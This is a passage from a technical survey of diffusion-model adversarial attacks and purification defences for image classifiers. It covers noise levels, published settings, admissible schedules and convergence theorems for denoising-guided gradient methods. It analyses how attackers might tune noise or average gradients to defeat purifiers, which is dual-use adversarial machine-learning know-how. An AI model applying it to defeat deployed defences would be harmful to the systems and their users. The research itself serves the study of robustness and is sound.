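To show how DDIM saves computation, Xue and colleagues give the example of K = 100 noise steps out of 1,000, which Diff-PGD can reverse in 4 of 40 DDIM steps. On the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, the variances of the first 100 steps add up to 0.1086. This gives ᾱ₁₀₀ = 0.897 and

σ₁₀₀ = √(1/0.897 − 1) ≈ 0.34

for pixels between −1 and 1. A 256 × 256 colour image has n = 196,608 values, so √n is 443 and the noise has a length of about 150. This length hardly varies from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of only 0.24.

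On this scale a budget of 16/255 is 0.1255, and a perturbation that uses the full budget at every pixel has a length of 443 × 0.1255 ≈ 56. The noise is therefore at least 2.7 times as long as the perturbation.

Despite this gap, the denoiser runs at roughly the right noise level, because it receives the image after the noise is added. In so many dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any fixed perturbation, so the combined length is about √(150² + 56²) = 160, only 7 per cent more than the noise alone. Skipping the noise would cause a mismatch, because the perturbed image is at most 56 from the clean one, whereas a denoiser set to σ = 0.34 is suited to images about 150 from the manifold. These distances differ by more than the factor ν = 2 that Permenter and Yuan use for CIFAR-10.

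The noise also does not hide the perturbation. It spreads over all 196,608 directions, with a standard deviation of 0.34 in each, while the perturbation lies along a single direction. A full-budget perturbation is about 164 times the noise's standard deviation in that direction, so a detector given the direction would find it easily. A denoiser removes the perturbation only to the extent that it does not resemble image content. An attack that searches through the denoiser can therefore find a perturbation that survives noise of much larger norm.

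Because of this gap, the noise covers both the attack and genuine image detail as faint as the perturbation, which the denoiser then has to estimate. The noise has the same L2 norm as a full-budget perturbation when σ equals ε on the same pixel scale, regardless of image size. For ε = 16/255, this happens near step 35.

### Too little noise and too much

For Gaussian data with standard deviation s, an ideal denoiser at noise level σ multiplies displacements by s²/(s² + σ²). More noise therefore removes more of an adversarial pattern, but also more of the image. Suppose that s is 0.1 for fine texture and 1 for coarse layout. At σ = 0.05, one call to the denoiser keeps 80 per cent of the texture and of any adversarial pattern in the same directions, so artefacts remain. At σ = 0.34, it keeps 8 per cent of the texture and 90 per cent of the layout. At step 300, where σ is 1.23, it keeps only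 40 per cent of the layout.

Running the full reverse process does not recover the lost detail. With many small DDIM steps, the texture returns to its natural strength and the image looks sharp, but at σ = 0.34 only 8 per cent of the texture's variance comes from the original image. The other 92 per cent comes from the added noise.

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) shows that, on a photograph of a panda, the type of diffusion model used in DiffPure starts to lose details such as a bamboo stick at σ = 4, and that the panda is no longer recognisable at σ = 16. Strong noise can also make the reverse process produce an image of another class, which is an error for a purifier but may count as a success for an attacker.

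The same σ removes more information from a small image than from a large one. Averaging N pixels reduces the noise to σ/√N. At σ = 16, the average of one colour channel over a 64 × 64 block has an error of 0.25, so a 256 × 256 photograph keeps a rough layout of sixteen blocks. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 × 32 pixels, so even its average colour has an error of 0.5 per channel.

### Published settings

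The next table converts published settings to σ and to the nearest step of the linear schedule. ScoreOpt and NADD are purifiers built on EDM, a family of diffusion models whose noise levels are already expressed as σ.

| Method | Published setting | σ | Nearest step of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-PGD, recommended range | K from 0.1T to 0.3T | 0.34 to 1.23 | 100 to 300 |
| Diff-PGD, main tests | 3 of 50 DDIM steps | 0.21 | 60 |
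| Diff-PGD, transfer and purification tests | 2 of 50 | 0.14 | 40 |
| Diff-PGD, styles and printed patches | 2 of 10 | 0.72 | 200 |
| Attack of Belousov and colleagues | Random, steps 10 to 396 | 0.04 to 2.0 | 10 to 396 |
| AdvDiffEdit | Starts at strength 0.3, then varies from 0.2 to 0.6 | Depends on the latent model | 300, then 200 to 600 on that model's schedule |
| DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | 0.1T | 0.34 | 100 |
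| ScoreOpt against BPDA | Random at each iteration | 0.40 to 0.60 | 118 to 171 |
| ScoreOpt against white-box PGD | Fixed | 0.25 | 74 |
| NADD | High noise with a correction | 16 | 740 |

The starting noise level depends on both the number of reverse steps, K, and the total number of diffusion steps. Xue and colleagues used K = 2 in several experiments, which gives a starting level of σ = 0.08 with 100 total steps and σ = 0.72 with 10. Their main tests used less noise than the range they recommend. They say that range works well empirically but publish no success rates for different values of K. At ε = 8/255, they report good success rates with starting levels of both 0.08 and 0.14, which suggests that Diff-PGD can work well from starting points below 0.1T.

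For an attack on a purifier, the results of Belousov and colleagues favour matching the defence's noise level over drawing one at random.

Stronger noise makes flips easier to find but harder to keep, so AdvDiffEdit is meant to lower the noise strength from pass to pass. After losing a flip, the attack multiplies the strength by a factor γ below 1, down to a minimum of 0.2. If no noise vector produces a flip, it divides the strength by γ, up to a maximum of 0.6.

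The attack rarely succeeds at the default starting strength of 0.3, so the strength usually has to rise before it does. The default run has five passes, so the strength can reach 0.6 only if γ is 0.84 or less. Refinement lowered success by 0.2 to 4.8 points at every cap that Wang and Cullina tested.

### Random noise levels in ScoreOpt

Purifiers face the same choice, and their designers have published more ablations. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, replace the reverse process with an optimisation called ScoreOpt. It starts from the received image x and takes gradient steps to reduce

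‖D(x + σz, σ) − x‖²,

drawing new noise z and a new σ from a chosen range at each iteration. If the denoiser acts as a projection, this is roughly the squared distance to the data manifold. Left to run, the optimisation pulls the image towards typical data and away from its own content, and accuracy falls on both clean and attacked images. A second term keeps the denoised image close to the denoised version of the input and prevents this decline.

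One version, ScoreOpt-O, updates the image itself. The other, ScoreOpt-N, updates the noisy image and then denoises it in one call. The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to 8/255.

| Version | Noise level σ | Clean images | Under BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreOpt-O | 0.30 to 0.50 | 93.16 | 79.30 |
| ScoreOpt-O | 0.30 to 0.60 | 92.38 | 81.05 |
| ScoreOpt-O | 0.40 to 0.60 | 90.78 | 82.85 |
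| ScoreOpt-N | 0.40 | 94.53 | 92.19 |
| ScoreOpt-N | 0.50 | 93.44 | 90.59 |
| ScoreOpt-N | 0.60 | 91.60 | 89.26 |

With ScoreOpt-O, more noise lowered clean accuracy and raised robustness, as expected. With ScoreOpt-N, the lowest noise level, 0.40, was best for both, so it was already enough to stop BPDA. But BPDA is a weak attack, and a different level might work best against a stronger one.

Zhang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 against white-box PGD and reported 67.68 per cent. The attack approximated the gradient with a single denoising call. They found that exact gradients gave almost identical success rates, but they tested this only on a ScoreOpt run with one optimisation step. The reported result used 20 steps, so the test does not establish how robust the 20-step version is.

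The number of denoising steps a purifier takes seems to matter less than the noise level it starts from. Zhang and colleagues tested Nie and colleagues' method on CIFAR-100 with a tuned starting level. Accuracy under BPDA was 40.03 per cent with one denoising step and 47.66 per cent with ten, and it stayed within one percentage point of 48 per cent between 20 and 80 steps.

### Noise amplification in NADD

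Nguyen and colleagues use far more noise than other purifiers. At σ = 16, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 887, eight times the largest possible distance between two images. Little of the picture survives, so NADD has to put the content back. After each reverse step it replaces the image by

(1 − w) · (denoised step) + w · (x + u),

where x is the received image, including any adversarial perturbation, and u is a random vector whose length lies in a narrow range. Nguyen and colleagues call this a ring correction because it aims at a ring around x and avoids x itself. The weight w decreases as the noise level falls, and the correction stops at σ = 0.585.

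Among starting levels from 0.5 to 32, 16 gave the best robustness, with little change in clean accuracy. The correction restores most of the content, so this result doesn't show that an ordinary purifier could use as much noise. If the correction never stops, it also restores the adversarial perturbation, and robust accuracy falls almost to zero. Stopping it at a higher noise level improves robustness to per-pixel attacks but lowers clean accuracy, which is the usual trade-off. The most important level may therefore be 0.585, where unassisted denoising begins. This is close to ScoreOpt's range.

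The ring radius is separate from both the budget and the noise level. Robustness was best with an outer radius between 0.4 and 1.0, and clean accuracy deteriorated beyond that. Nguyen and colleagues also state a theorem that the image stays within the outer radius of the input with high probability if w is large enough. The proof does not support this bound, because it applies an inequality for a single Gaussian number to the length of a noise vector in n dimensions, which is about √n times larger, or 55 times on CIFAR-10. Even as stated, the theorem requires w to be at least 0.995 for 38 steps, a noise level of 16, a radius of 0.6 and 95 per cent confidence, and each step would then amount to copying the input back.

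On CIFAR-10, NADD kept 59.52 per cent accuracy under 200 PGD iterations with 20 noise draws each, compared with 55.82 per cent for Lee and Kim's eight-round purifier. Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that the extra noise helps by misleading attackers who estimate gradients through the diffusion model. If so, an attacker could reduce this advantage by averaging over more draws, as Kassis and colleagues did against DiffPure.

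### Admissible schedules

After choosing a starting noise level σ, the attacker or defender must decide how quickly to reduce it. Permenter and Yuan derive a condition on this rate from their relative-error model. The model guarantees a relative projection error of at most r only while √n·σ is within a factor ν of the distance to the manifold. Each DDIM step multiplies σ by 1 − β and the distance by a factor between 1 − (1 + r)β and 1 − (1 − r)β. If σ falls too quickly, the small differences between these factors add up until √n·σ is no longer within a factor ν of the distance.

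They call a schedule admissible if, after every step, the products over all steps so far satisfy

(1/ν) ∏(1 − (1 − r)βᵢ) ≤ ∏(1 − βᵢ) ≤ ν ∏(1 − (1 + r)βᵢ).

A geometric schedule uses the same β throughout. For N steps, the right-hand inequality is the stricter one, and taking its N-th root gives the exact condition

β ≤ c/(r + c), with c = 1 − ν^(−1/N).

With r = 0.1, ν = 2 and N = 50, c is 0.0138 and β can be at most 0.121, so each noise level must be at least 0.88 times the previous one. Over 50 steps at this limit, σ falls about 630-fold and the distance to the manifold falls at least 320-fold. As N grows, with β at its limit, the bound on the distance approaches 1/512 of the starting distance rather than zero. Permenter and Yuan therefore make the last step a full one, with β = 1.

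These values of r and ν describe an ideal denoiser, so 0.88 is an example, not a rule for trained networks. Permenter and Yuan's sampler used a ratio of 0.85, which lowers the noise slightly faster than the condition allows. In a test with ten DDIM steps on CIFAR-10, their geometric schedule reached an FID of 13.25, compared with 16.86 for the usual evenly spaced steps. Most of the gain came from starting at a lower noise level, which alone brought the evenly spaced schedule to 14.18.

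Kong, Wang and Srikant (2026), in *Noise Schedule Design for Diffusion Models*, derive a similarly shaped schedule by a different method. They bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence between generated and real data by two terms, one for starting from pure noise and one for taking finite steps, and choose the schedule that minimises the bound. The resulting error is of order n/N, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of steps. One of their explicit solutions is an exponential schedule whose rate depends on N. At high noise, it multiplies σ by about exp(−log(1 + N)/N) per step. For 50 steps this factor is about 0.92, which is within Permenter and Yuan's limit.

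The proofs for these explicit schedules assume strongly log-concave data or a mixture of round Gaussians, and photographs satisfy neither assumption. The advice to adapt the schedule to the number of steps has some experimental support. Kong and colleagues found that a linear schedule gave much better FID than a sigmoid one with ten denoiser calls, but the sigmoid schedule was generally better with more calls. A schedule tuned for fifty reverse steps may therefore work poorly for an attacker who can run only three or four.

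Both analyses concern sampling without an attack objective. Permenter and Yuan also assume that √n·σ exactly equals the distance from the manifold at the start. In Diff-PGD's main tests, a full-budget perturbation perpendicular to the noise would make the starting distance up to 17 per cent too large, which uses up part of the mismatch that the factor ν allows.

Gradient steps taken between denoising steps are harder to accommodate. A PGD step of η = 2/255 changes each pixel by 0.016 on the −1 to 1 scale. This is negligible at σ = 0.34, but at σ = 0.01 the step is longer than the noise displacement. If it points off the manifold, it nearly doubles the distance to the manifold, which almost uses up the allowed factor of ν = 2 in one step. Gradient steps must therefore shrink with the noise level for the denoiser's error bound to keep holding, and convergence proofs for the combined method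 need their own schedule assumptions.

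## Convergence of gradient steps combined with denoising

If a denoiser approximately projects onto the data manifold, then taking a gradient step and denoising the result should behave much like projected gradient descent. Several groups have proved versions of this, motivated by problems such as planning a vehicle's path, designing an aerofoil or restoring an image. In these problems, a diffusion model has learned what feasible solutions look like and a separate objective ranks them. None of this work addresses adversarial attacks, but its theorems are the closest thing to a convergence theory for diffusion-guided attacks.

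The general problem is to

minimise φ(x) over x in M,

where φ is a differentiable objective and the solver knows the set M only through a denoiser trained on samples from it. An attacker would set φ(x) = −L(f(x), y), so that minimising φ maximises the victim's loss.

### The gradient step inside the denoiser

*Denoising as Projection*, in which Zhang and colleagues proved several of the error bounds given earlier, also proposes an algorithm called denoising-corrected gradient guidance (DCG). It changes one term of a DDIM step:

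xₜ₋₁ = (1 − β) xₜ + β D(xₜ − η∇φ(xₜ), σₜ).

The usual form of guidance denoises first and adds the gradient afterwards:

xₜ₋₁ = (1 − β) xₜ + β D(xₜ, σₜ) − η′∇φ(xₜ).

AdvDiff and ScoreAdv follow this second pattern. In DCG, the gradient affects the next image only through the denoiser, which removes most of the gradient's component pointing off M. Each step requires one gradient of φ and one denoiser call, and the solver never differentiates the denoiser.

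Like DCG, HAM and the query attack of Chen, Cheng and colleagues move the latent before a DDIM step. They then apply the whole DDIM step to the moved latent, and a fraction 1 − β of the raw move passes through without denoising. DCG instead mixes the denoised point with the original xₜ, which does not contain the new move.

### A worked example

Take the earlier case of data on the horizontal axis with mean 0 and variance 1. Write a point as (a, b) and let

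φ(a, b) = ½(a − 2)² + ½b² + a + b.

The gradient is (a − 1, b + 1). The unconstrained minimum is at (1, −1), and the minimum on the axis b = 0 is at (1, 0).

At σ = 0.5, the ideal denoiser maps (a, b) to (0.8a, 0). DCG starts at (2, 1), where the gradient is (1, 2), with η = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The gradient step gives (1.5, 0), which the denoiser maps to (1.2, 0). The next iterate is 0.9 · (2, 1) + 0.1 · (1.2, 0) = (1.92, 0.9).

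If σ stays at 0.5, the vertical coordinate keeps shrinking by 10 per cent per step, and the horizontal one settles where a = 0.8(0.5a + 0.5), which gives a = 0.67. The iteration therefore ends near (0.67, 0) instead of (1, 0). The denoiser causes this bias by pulling every point towards the mean of the data. In general the resting point is a = 1/(1 + σ²/η), which is also the minimiser on the axis of

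φ(a, b) + (σ²/2η) a².

Zhang and colleagues derive the same penalty for any Gaussian on a subspace, replacing a² with a squared length that weights each direction by one over its variance.

Lowering the noise shrinks the bias. The resting point is 0.98 at σ = 0.1 and 0.9998 at σ = 0.01. Running DCG from (2, 1) while σ falls by 10 per cent per step from 0.5 to about 0.005 takes 44 steps and ends at (1.08, 0.01). The remaining error is mostly due to stopping before convergence, since the distance to the target shrinks by only about 5 per cent per step at low noise.

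With the gradient step after denoising and η′ = βη, the vertical coordinate settles at −0.33 at every noise level, where the denoiser's pull towards the axis balances the gradient's push away from it. AdvDiff avoids this fixed offset because its push shrinks with σ², but it is designed to sample from a distribution rather than to find a minimiser.

### What the theorems guarantee

Zhang and colleagues' theorems all assume an ideal denoiser, deterministic DDIM steps and a noise level that falls by the same fraction β at each step. They also assume that ∇φ changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved.

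For Gaussian data on a subspace, φ must also be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as ½μ‖x‖² for some μ > 0. The theorem combines the excess of the penalised objective, the squared distance to the subspace and a term in σ² into one quantity. Once the noise is low enough, this quantity shrinks at least by the factor 1 − ηβμc per step, where c is below 1 and depends on the noise and the smallest variance in the data. In the worked example, c = 0.8 at σ = 0.5, so the guaranteed reduction is at least 4 per cent per step. The distance to the subspace shrinks by exactly β per step.

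If M is instead a compact convex set and the data density on it is bounded above and away from zero, strong convexity again gives geometric convergence from any starting point and any starting noise level.

A classifier's loss is not convex, so the non-convex theorem matters more for attacks. It measures progress by the projected gradient

Γ(p) = [p − proj(p − η∇φ(p))]/η,

which is zero exactly at the stationary points of φ on M. With pₜ = proj(xₜ), the theorem states that over T steps

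min ‖Γ(pₜ)‖² ≤ Δ/(αT), where α = βη(1 − βηℓ/2).

The constant Δ accounts for the range of φ on M, the starting distance from M and the starting noise. The smallest projected gradient is therefore of order 1/√T. The iterate that attains it need not be the last one, and the user has no direct way to identify it.

### The proof as inexact projected gradient descent

The proof compares each DCG step with one that uses the exact projection. For a point p in M, let d = proj(p − η∇φ(p)) − p = −ηΓ(p). The exact step moves p to p̄ = p + βd, which stays in M because M is convex.

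The projection is the nearest point of M, so it is at least as close to p − η∇φ(p) as any other point of M is. Comparing it with the points between it and p gives

∇φ(p) · d ≤ −‖d‖²/η.

The direction d therefore goes downhill. The bound on how fast ∇φ changes limits how much curvature can spoil the descent, and together these facts give

φ(p̄) ≤ φ(p) − βη(1 − βηℓ/2) ‖Γ(p)‖².

The real iterate differs from p̄ because xₜ is not quite on M and the denoiser is not quite the projection. Zhang and colleagues show that the projection of xₜ₋₁ lies within

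(1 + βηℓ) dist(xₜ) + βCσₜ

of p̄, where Cσₜ is their bound on the denoiser's error. Both dist(xₜ) and σₜ shrink by at least the fraction β per step, so the errors form geometric series with finite sums. Adding up the descent inequality over all steps leaves only the first and last values of φ and these sums, and dividing by αT gives the theorem.

Let x* be the minimiser of φ on M. Under strong convexity, the exact step shrinks φ(p) − φ(x*) + ‖p − x*‖²/(2η) by a constant factor, and the same error bounds then give geometric convergence.

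### Why extra steps may not help

Dividing the same noise range into more steps does not improve the bound, despite its 1/√T rate, because the noise schedule links T and β. If σ falls from σ_start to σ_end by the same small fraction at each of T steps, then βT is about log(σ_start/σ_end), so αT is about η log(σ_start/σ_end).

The worked example behaves the same way. Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.005 takes 44 steps at β = 0.1 and 458 steps at β = 0.01, but both runs reduce the initial error to roughly a tenth.

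The attacker must quadruple log(σ_start/σ_end) to halve the bound on the projected gradient. Starting at σ = 0.34, the DiffPure level on CIFAR-10, and ending at 0.01 gives a logarithm of 3.5. Quadrupling it would require lowering σ_end to about 3 × 10⁻⁷, far below the lowest level on the schedule of Ho and colleagues. The attacker could hold σ at 0.01 and keep iterating, but the denoiser's error would stop shrinking and the bound could not fall below a fixed level.

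### Curved manifolds

For a smooth compact manifold M, the theorem is local. The iterates must start within r/2 of M, and the noise must already be low. Here r is at most the smaller of the reach and 1/(6κ), where κ bounds the curvature. Under these conditions, DCG stays near M, and the smallest gradient along the manifold is again of order 1/√T.

The proof tracks φ(proj(x)) + dist(x)²/(160η), which lets a small rise in one term offset a fall in the other. Each step lowers this quantity by at least

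(βη/480) ‖grad φ‖² + β dist(x)²/(2000η),

apart from an error term, where grad φ is the part of the gradient tangent to M at the nearest point.

The constants are very conservative. If ℓ, κ and the largest gradient are all 1, and only the curvature limits r, the theorem requires η ≤ 0.02 and β ≤ 0.049. If the constant corresponding to Δ is also 1, guaranteeing a gradient of 0.1 takes about 49 million steps, during which the noise would fall by a factor of 10 to the power of a million. Real runs can converge much faster, but the theorem gives no usable stopping rule.

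### Tests on planning problems

Zhang and colleagues tested whether DCG keeps solutions feasible. In one test, the diffusion model generated positions, headings and controls for a simulated wheeled vehicle, and φ measured the squared distance from a reference path. A plan lies on M only if its controls would produce its positions. For one of the three reference paths, the table gives the average tracking cost of the planned path and of the path the vehicle followed when it executed the controls.

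| Method | Planned cost | Executed cost |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 6.54 | 6.36 |
| Gradient after denoising | 0.05 | 3.88 |
| Gradient inside the denoiser (DCG) | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Adding the gradient after denoising produced a plan that followed the path almost perfectly, but its execution did not. DCG kept most of its improvement in execution. Its lead was much smaller on standard simulated-robot benchmarks, for example 94.8 points to 93.0 on a hopping task.

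The learned-model tests on convex sets used a cosine noise schedule, which the theorems do not cover. DCG still came close to the constrained optimum, so this behaviour does not seem to depend on the exact schedule. None of these tests used images or classifiers.

### Landing with the Score

Kharitenko and colleagues use the denoiser's Jacobian J as well as its output. Both algorithms in their *Landing with the Score* work at one fixed, low noise level.

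Denoising Riemannian gradient descent repeats

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = D(x⁽ᵏ⁾ − ηJ∇φ(x⁽ᵏ⁾), σ).

Near the manifold M, the Jacobian approximately keeps only the tangent part of the gradient, and the outer denoising brings the point back to M. Kharitenko and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient along M over N iterations is of order 1/N, plus a remainder set by the noise level and the learning error, so the best iterate again has a gradient of order 1/√N plus a remainder. Unlike the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, theirs depends on an accurate Jacobian.

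The second algorithm, the denoising landing flow, moves continuously along

dx/ds = −J∇φ(D(x, σ)) + λ(D(x, σ) − x).

With an ideal denoiser, this is steepest descent on

φ(D(x, σ)) − λσ² log p_σ(x).

The first term is the objective evaluated at the denoised point. The second penalises points that are improbable under the blurred data distribution, and its pull towards D(x, σ) makes the flow "land" on M. When λ = 0, only the first term remains. This term is Diff-PGD's loss with a single denoiser call and no added noise, so the theory of this flow is the closest published theory to Diff-PGD.

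The next table shows where the methods settle in the worked example, with η = 0.5 where a step size applies.

| Method | At σ = 0.5 | As σ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DCG | (0.67, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient after denoising | (0.71, −0.33) | (1, −0.33) |
| Riemannian gradient descent | (0.62, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Landing flow, λ = 1 | (0.95, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Landing flow, λ = 0 | (1.25, starting height) | (1, starting height) |

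In the last row, which omits the landing term, the flow stops at a = 1.25. The denoiser maps this to 0.8 · 1.25 = 1, the constrained minimiser, so optimising through the denoiser compensates for its pull towards the mean. But the denoiser's output does not depend on the vertical coordinate, so neither does the loss, and the point itself never moves towards the axis. Diff-PGD's two outputs differ in the same way, since the denoised image may be realistic while the perturbed image still contains whatever the denoiser removes.

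The convergence theorem for the landing flow breaks down in this case. If C is the largest gradient of φ near M and e is the learned error in the denoiser and its Jacobian, every limit point lies within

½(C/λ + 1)(e + Kσ|log σ|³)

of M, for some constant K. As λ falls to zero, this bound grows without limit, as the example suggests it must.

Kharitenko and colleagues tested the landing flow on sets of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 orthogonal matrices, using a score network trained on 20,000 samples. The flow found matrices with a lower objective than any in the training set, and lower noise gave more accurate results. In a control problem, Riemannian gradient descent strayed far from feasible trajectories before recovering. Zhang and colleagues found that this descent method became nearly feasible within a few steps in their convex tests but stalled at a worse objective than DCG. They suspect the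 cause is bias from using a single noise level, which also explains the method's value of 0.62 in the table. On one of the vehicle paths, however, its executed cost was slightly lower than DCG's (0.18 compared with 0.22).

### Guidance over repeated rounds

The earlier paper *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) explains why a raw gradient makes poor guidance. It considers data on a subspace and a linear objective whose gradient g is perpendicular to that subspace. For one noise schedule, it proves that if the guidance strength stays above b, the average sample late in the process is still more than 0.08b‖g‖ from the subspace.

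To fix this, they apply the guidance to the denoised estimate. They choose a target value v and add the negative gradient of (v − g · D(x, σ))², which is a multiple of Jᵀg, where J is the Jacobian of D with respect to x. For any data distribution on a subspace, an ideal denoiser's Jacobian maps every vector into that subspace, so the guidance also lies in it.

To handle an objective that is not linear, they work in rounds. Each round generates a batch of samples with the reverse process, averages them, computes ∇φ at the average and uses this fixed gradient to guide the next batch. For convex φ and a denoiser that is linear in x, the mean of the generated samples approaches the minimiser of

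φ(x) + (λ/2) · (distance from the data mean)²,

with distance measured relative to the spread of the data. The gap shrinks roughly like (ℓ/λ)ᴷ over K rounds, where ℓ uses the same measure of distance. The theorem requires λ > ℓ, so the user cannot choose an arbitrarily weak penalty. In the worked example ℓ = 1 and the penalised minimiser is (1/(1 + λ), 0), so the mean would converge to a point below 0.5 instead of to 1. At λ = 2 it would be 0.33.

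Unlike DCG's bias, this bias does not disappear as the noise falls, and removing it requires retraining. Guo and colleagues prove that if the diffusion model also learns from its own guided samples after each round, the gap to the true minimum on the subspace shrinks as 1/K, up to logarithmic factors. In their simulation, though, this fine-tuning made samples drift further off the subspace.

They also guided Stable Diffusion to increase the output of an image classifier whose final layer they had replaced with a random one. The output rose and then levelled off, while the pictures became more abstract. Attackers also optimise the output of a neural network, so they may see the same effects. The subspace theorem covers only flat sets.

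### Recovery from measurements

Leong and Traonmilin (2025), in *A Recovery Theory for Diffusion Priors*, study a narrower problem with a more definite answer. An unknown signal x* lies in M, and the user knows A and the measurements Ax*, where A is a matrix with fewer rows than columns. Each iteration denoises and then takes a gradient step to fit the measurements:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = D(x⁽ᵏ⁾, σ_k) − ηAᵀ(A D(x⁽ᵏ⁾, σ_k) − Ax*).

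The theorem needs the measurements to distinguish points of M from one another. Formally, ηAᵀA must act almost like the identity on differences between two such points, with a relative error of at most ρ. The projection must also not magnify distances to points of M by more than a factor q, where q = 1 for convex sets and q ≤ 2 in general. If ρq < 1 and the denoiser's error tends to zero, the distance to the true signal after k iterations is at most a constant times

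(ρq)^(k/2) + the largest denoiser error in the second half of the run.

For data spread evenly over a compact convex set, the denoiser's error is of order σ√log(1/σ). Once the first term is small, the noise schedule therefore determines the convergence rate, and only a geometric schedule gives geometric convergence. Ignoring constants, the denoiser's error term after 100 iterations is about 0.02 if σ_k = 1/k and about 0.00009 if σ_k = 0.9ᵏ.

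Leong and Traonmilin also prove global convergence for one non-convex set, a union of subspaces with Gaussian data on each. The denoiser averages the projections onto two subspaces at points halfway between them, much as it does between clusters of images. They show that the measurements eventually drive the iterates away from these points and towards the subspace that contains x*. In an experiment with eight five-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space and 20 measurements, the iterates first approached the boundary between subspaces, then left it and converged quickly. Of the four schedules they tried, the geometric one had the shortest initial phase before this fast convergence.

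An attack has no counterpart to x*, the single correct image that the measurements identify. Many different images may optimise a classifier's loss, and the loss does not keep the search away from the regions between clusters where the denoiser fails.

### Which results carry over to Diff-PGD

Diff-PGD differentiates its loss through the denoiser, and its only projection is clipping to the pixel budget, so a simpler theorem than those above covers an idealised version of it. Here M is the box of allowed pixel values, which is convex and has an exact projection, and φ is −L(f(R(x, K)), y) with fixed noise draws. If φ is smooth and the attacker uses ordinary gradient steps with η < 2/ℓ, the descent argument applies with β = 1 and no denoiser error. The best of N iterates then has a projected gradient of order 1/√N.

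This result concerns stationary points of the attack loss in the box and does not bound the perturbed image's distance from the data manifold. It holds whether or not the denoiser resembles a projection. The smoothness constant ℓ can also be very large, because it includes the curvature of the denoiser. For two data points at −1 and 1, where D(x, σ) = tanh(x/σ²), the second derivative of the denoiser reaches 12 at σ = 0.5 and 7,700 at σ = 0.1. For a loss with slope 1, the largest step size the theorem allows would drop from 0.16 to 0.0003.

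The actual attack uses the sign of the gradient, which none of the theorems cover. Combining sign steps with a projection can lower the loss that the attack is trying to raise. Suppose the data lie on a line along (1, −2) and the attack loss has gradient (5, 1). An ordinary gradient step projected onto the line raises the loss. The sign step (1, 1) projects to (−0.2, 0.4), which changes the loss by 5 · (−0.2) + 0.4 = −0.6.

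Differentiating through the denoiser avoids this failure. The gradient that reaches the input is then (0.6, −1.2), its sign is (1, −1), and projecting that step onto the line raises the loss by 1.8. In general, a small step of size η along the signs of an exact gradient raises the loss by η times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A DCG-style attack that used sign steps could still fail this way, because it never differentiates the denoiser. But the argument covers only small steps on a fixed loss. Diff-PGD draws new noise at every iteration and keeps η constant, so it is not guaranteed to converge to a stationary point.

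DCG has no pixel budget, so like an unrestricted latent search it could change what the picture shows instead of fooling the victim. An attack needs to stay both on the data manifold M and inside the box of allowed pixel changes, and denoising followed by clipping is not a projection onto their intersection. Suppose the data lie on the line through the origin and (3, 1), and each coordinate can move at most 1 from the origin. Clipping the point (3, 1) gives (1, 1), which is off the line. The farthest allowed point on the line in that direction is (1, 1/3). If M is curved, the intersection may also have corners or separate pieces, but the manifold theorem assumes a smooth surface without edges.

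The manifold theorem limits each gradient step to a quarter of r. Diff-PGD's usual step of 2/255 per pixel moves a 256 × 256 colour image by about 7 in Euclidean distance, for pixels between −1 and 1. A DCG step of that length would satisfy the theorem only if 1/κ, roughly the radius of the manifold's tightest bend, were at least 167. Nobody has measured that radius for photographs.

The theorems also assume, as Lamperski's does, that ∇φ changes gradually, which is not true for ResNet-50. Victim models with smooth activation functions satisfy this assumption locally, but their ℓ is unknown, so an attacker cannot check whether a given η is small enough.

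**Learned denoisers.** In Zhang and colleagues' proof, a learned denoiser's error of at most e adds to the projection error. The resulting guarantee is weak because, with a constant error e, the bound on the gradient along the manifold cannot fall below about 54e/η. At η = 0.02, a Euclidean error of 0.01 leaves a bound of about 27, which is useless if the gradient never exceeds 1.

Training theory does not yet guarantee the accuracy these proofs require. Huang and colleagues bound the mean-square distance between the learned denoiser and the projection, with constants that depend on the number of pixel values. A small average error can hide large errors at the points an optimiser moves towards. Shen and colleagues bound the error at every point near the manifold, but they assume the training loss is small throughout a neighbourhood of each training image, whereas ordinary training makes it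 small only on average.

Diff-PGD and the landing flow also depend on the denoiser's Jacobian, which is often inaccurate in trained models. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient of the composed loss even if the Jacobian is not symmetric, so the attack still ascends its own loss. However, an inaccurate Jacobian undermines the claim that this gradient follows the data manifold.

**Stationary points and wrong labels.** A convergence theorem for an attack does not guarantee that the attack succeeds. If the victim gives the true label a probability of 0.9999, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is only 0.0001 times the gradient of the label's log-odds. The clean image is then almost stationary and can satisfy a best-iterate bound before the attack takes a step. An attack can also converge to a local maximum of the loss where the victim still predicts the true label.

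A misclassified image need not be a stationary point of the loss. A typical attack crosses the decision boundary while the loss is still rising, and an attacker who only wants a wrong label can stop there. The theorem that would help such an attacker is a bound on the number of steps needed to reach the boundary. Proving one would require assumptions about where the victim model's errors lie, and none of these papers makes such assumptions.

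## Guarantees for random search and for reconstructing training data

The convergence theorems so far assume that the attacker has gradients. An attacker with only query access estimates gradients from random trial points, as in the latent query attacks, and the guarantees then depend on how far away those points are.

### Choosing the trial radius

Let φ be the loss that the attacker wants to lower, and let the trial radius ζ be the distance from the current point x to each trial point. For a unit vector u, the one-sided estimate of the slope along u is [φ(x + ζu) − φ(x)]/ζ. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) prove in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* that the estimate's error is at most ½ℓζ if ∇φ changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved. This bound shrinks with ζ, so the smallest radius is best if this error is the only concern.

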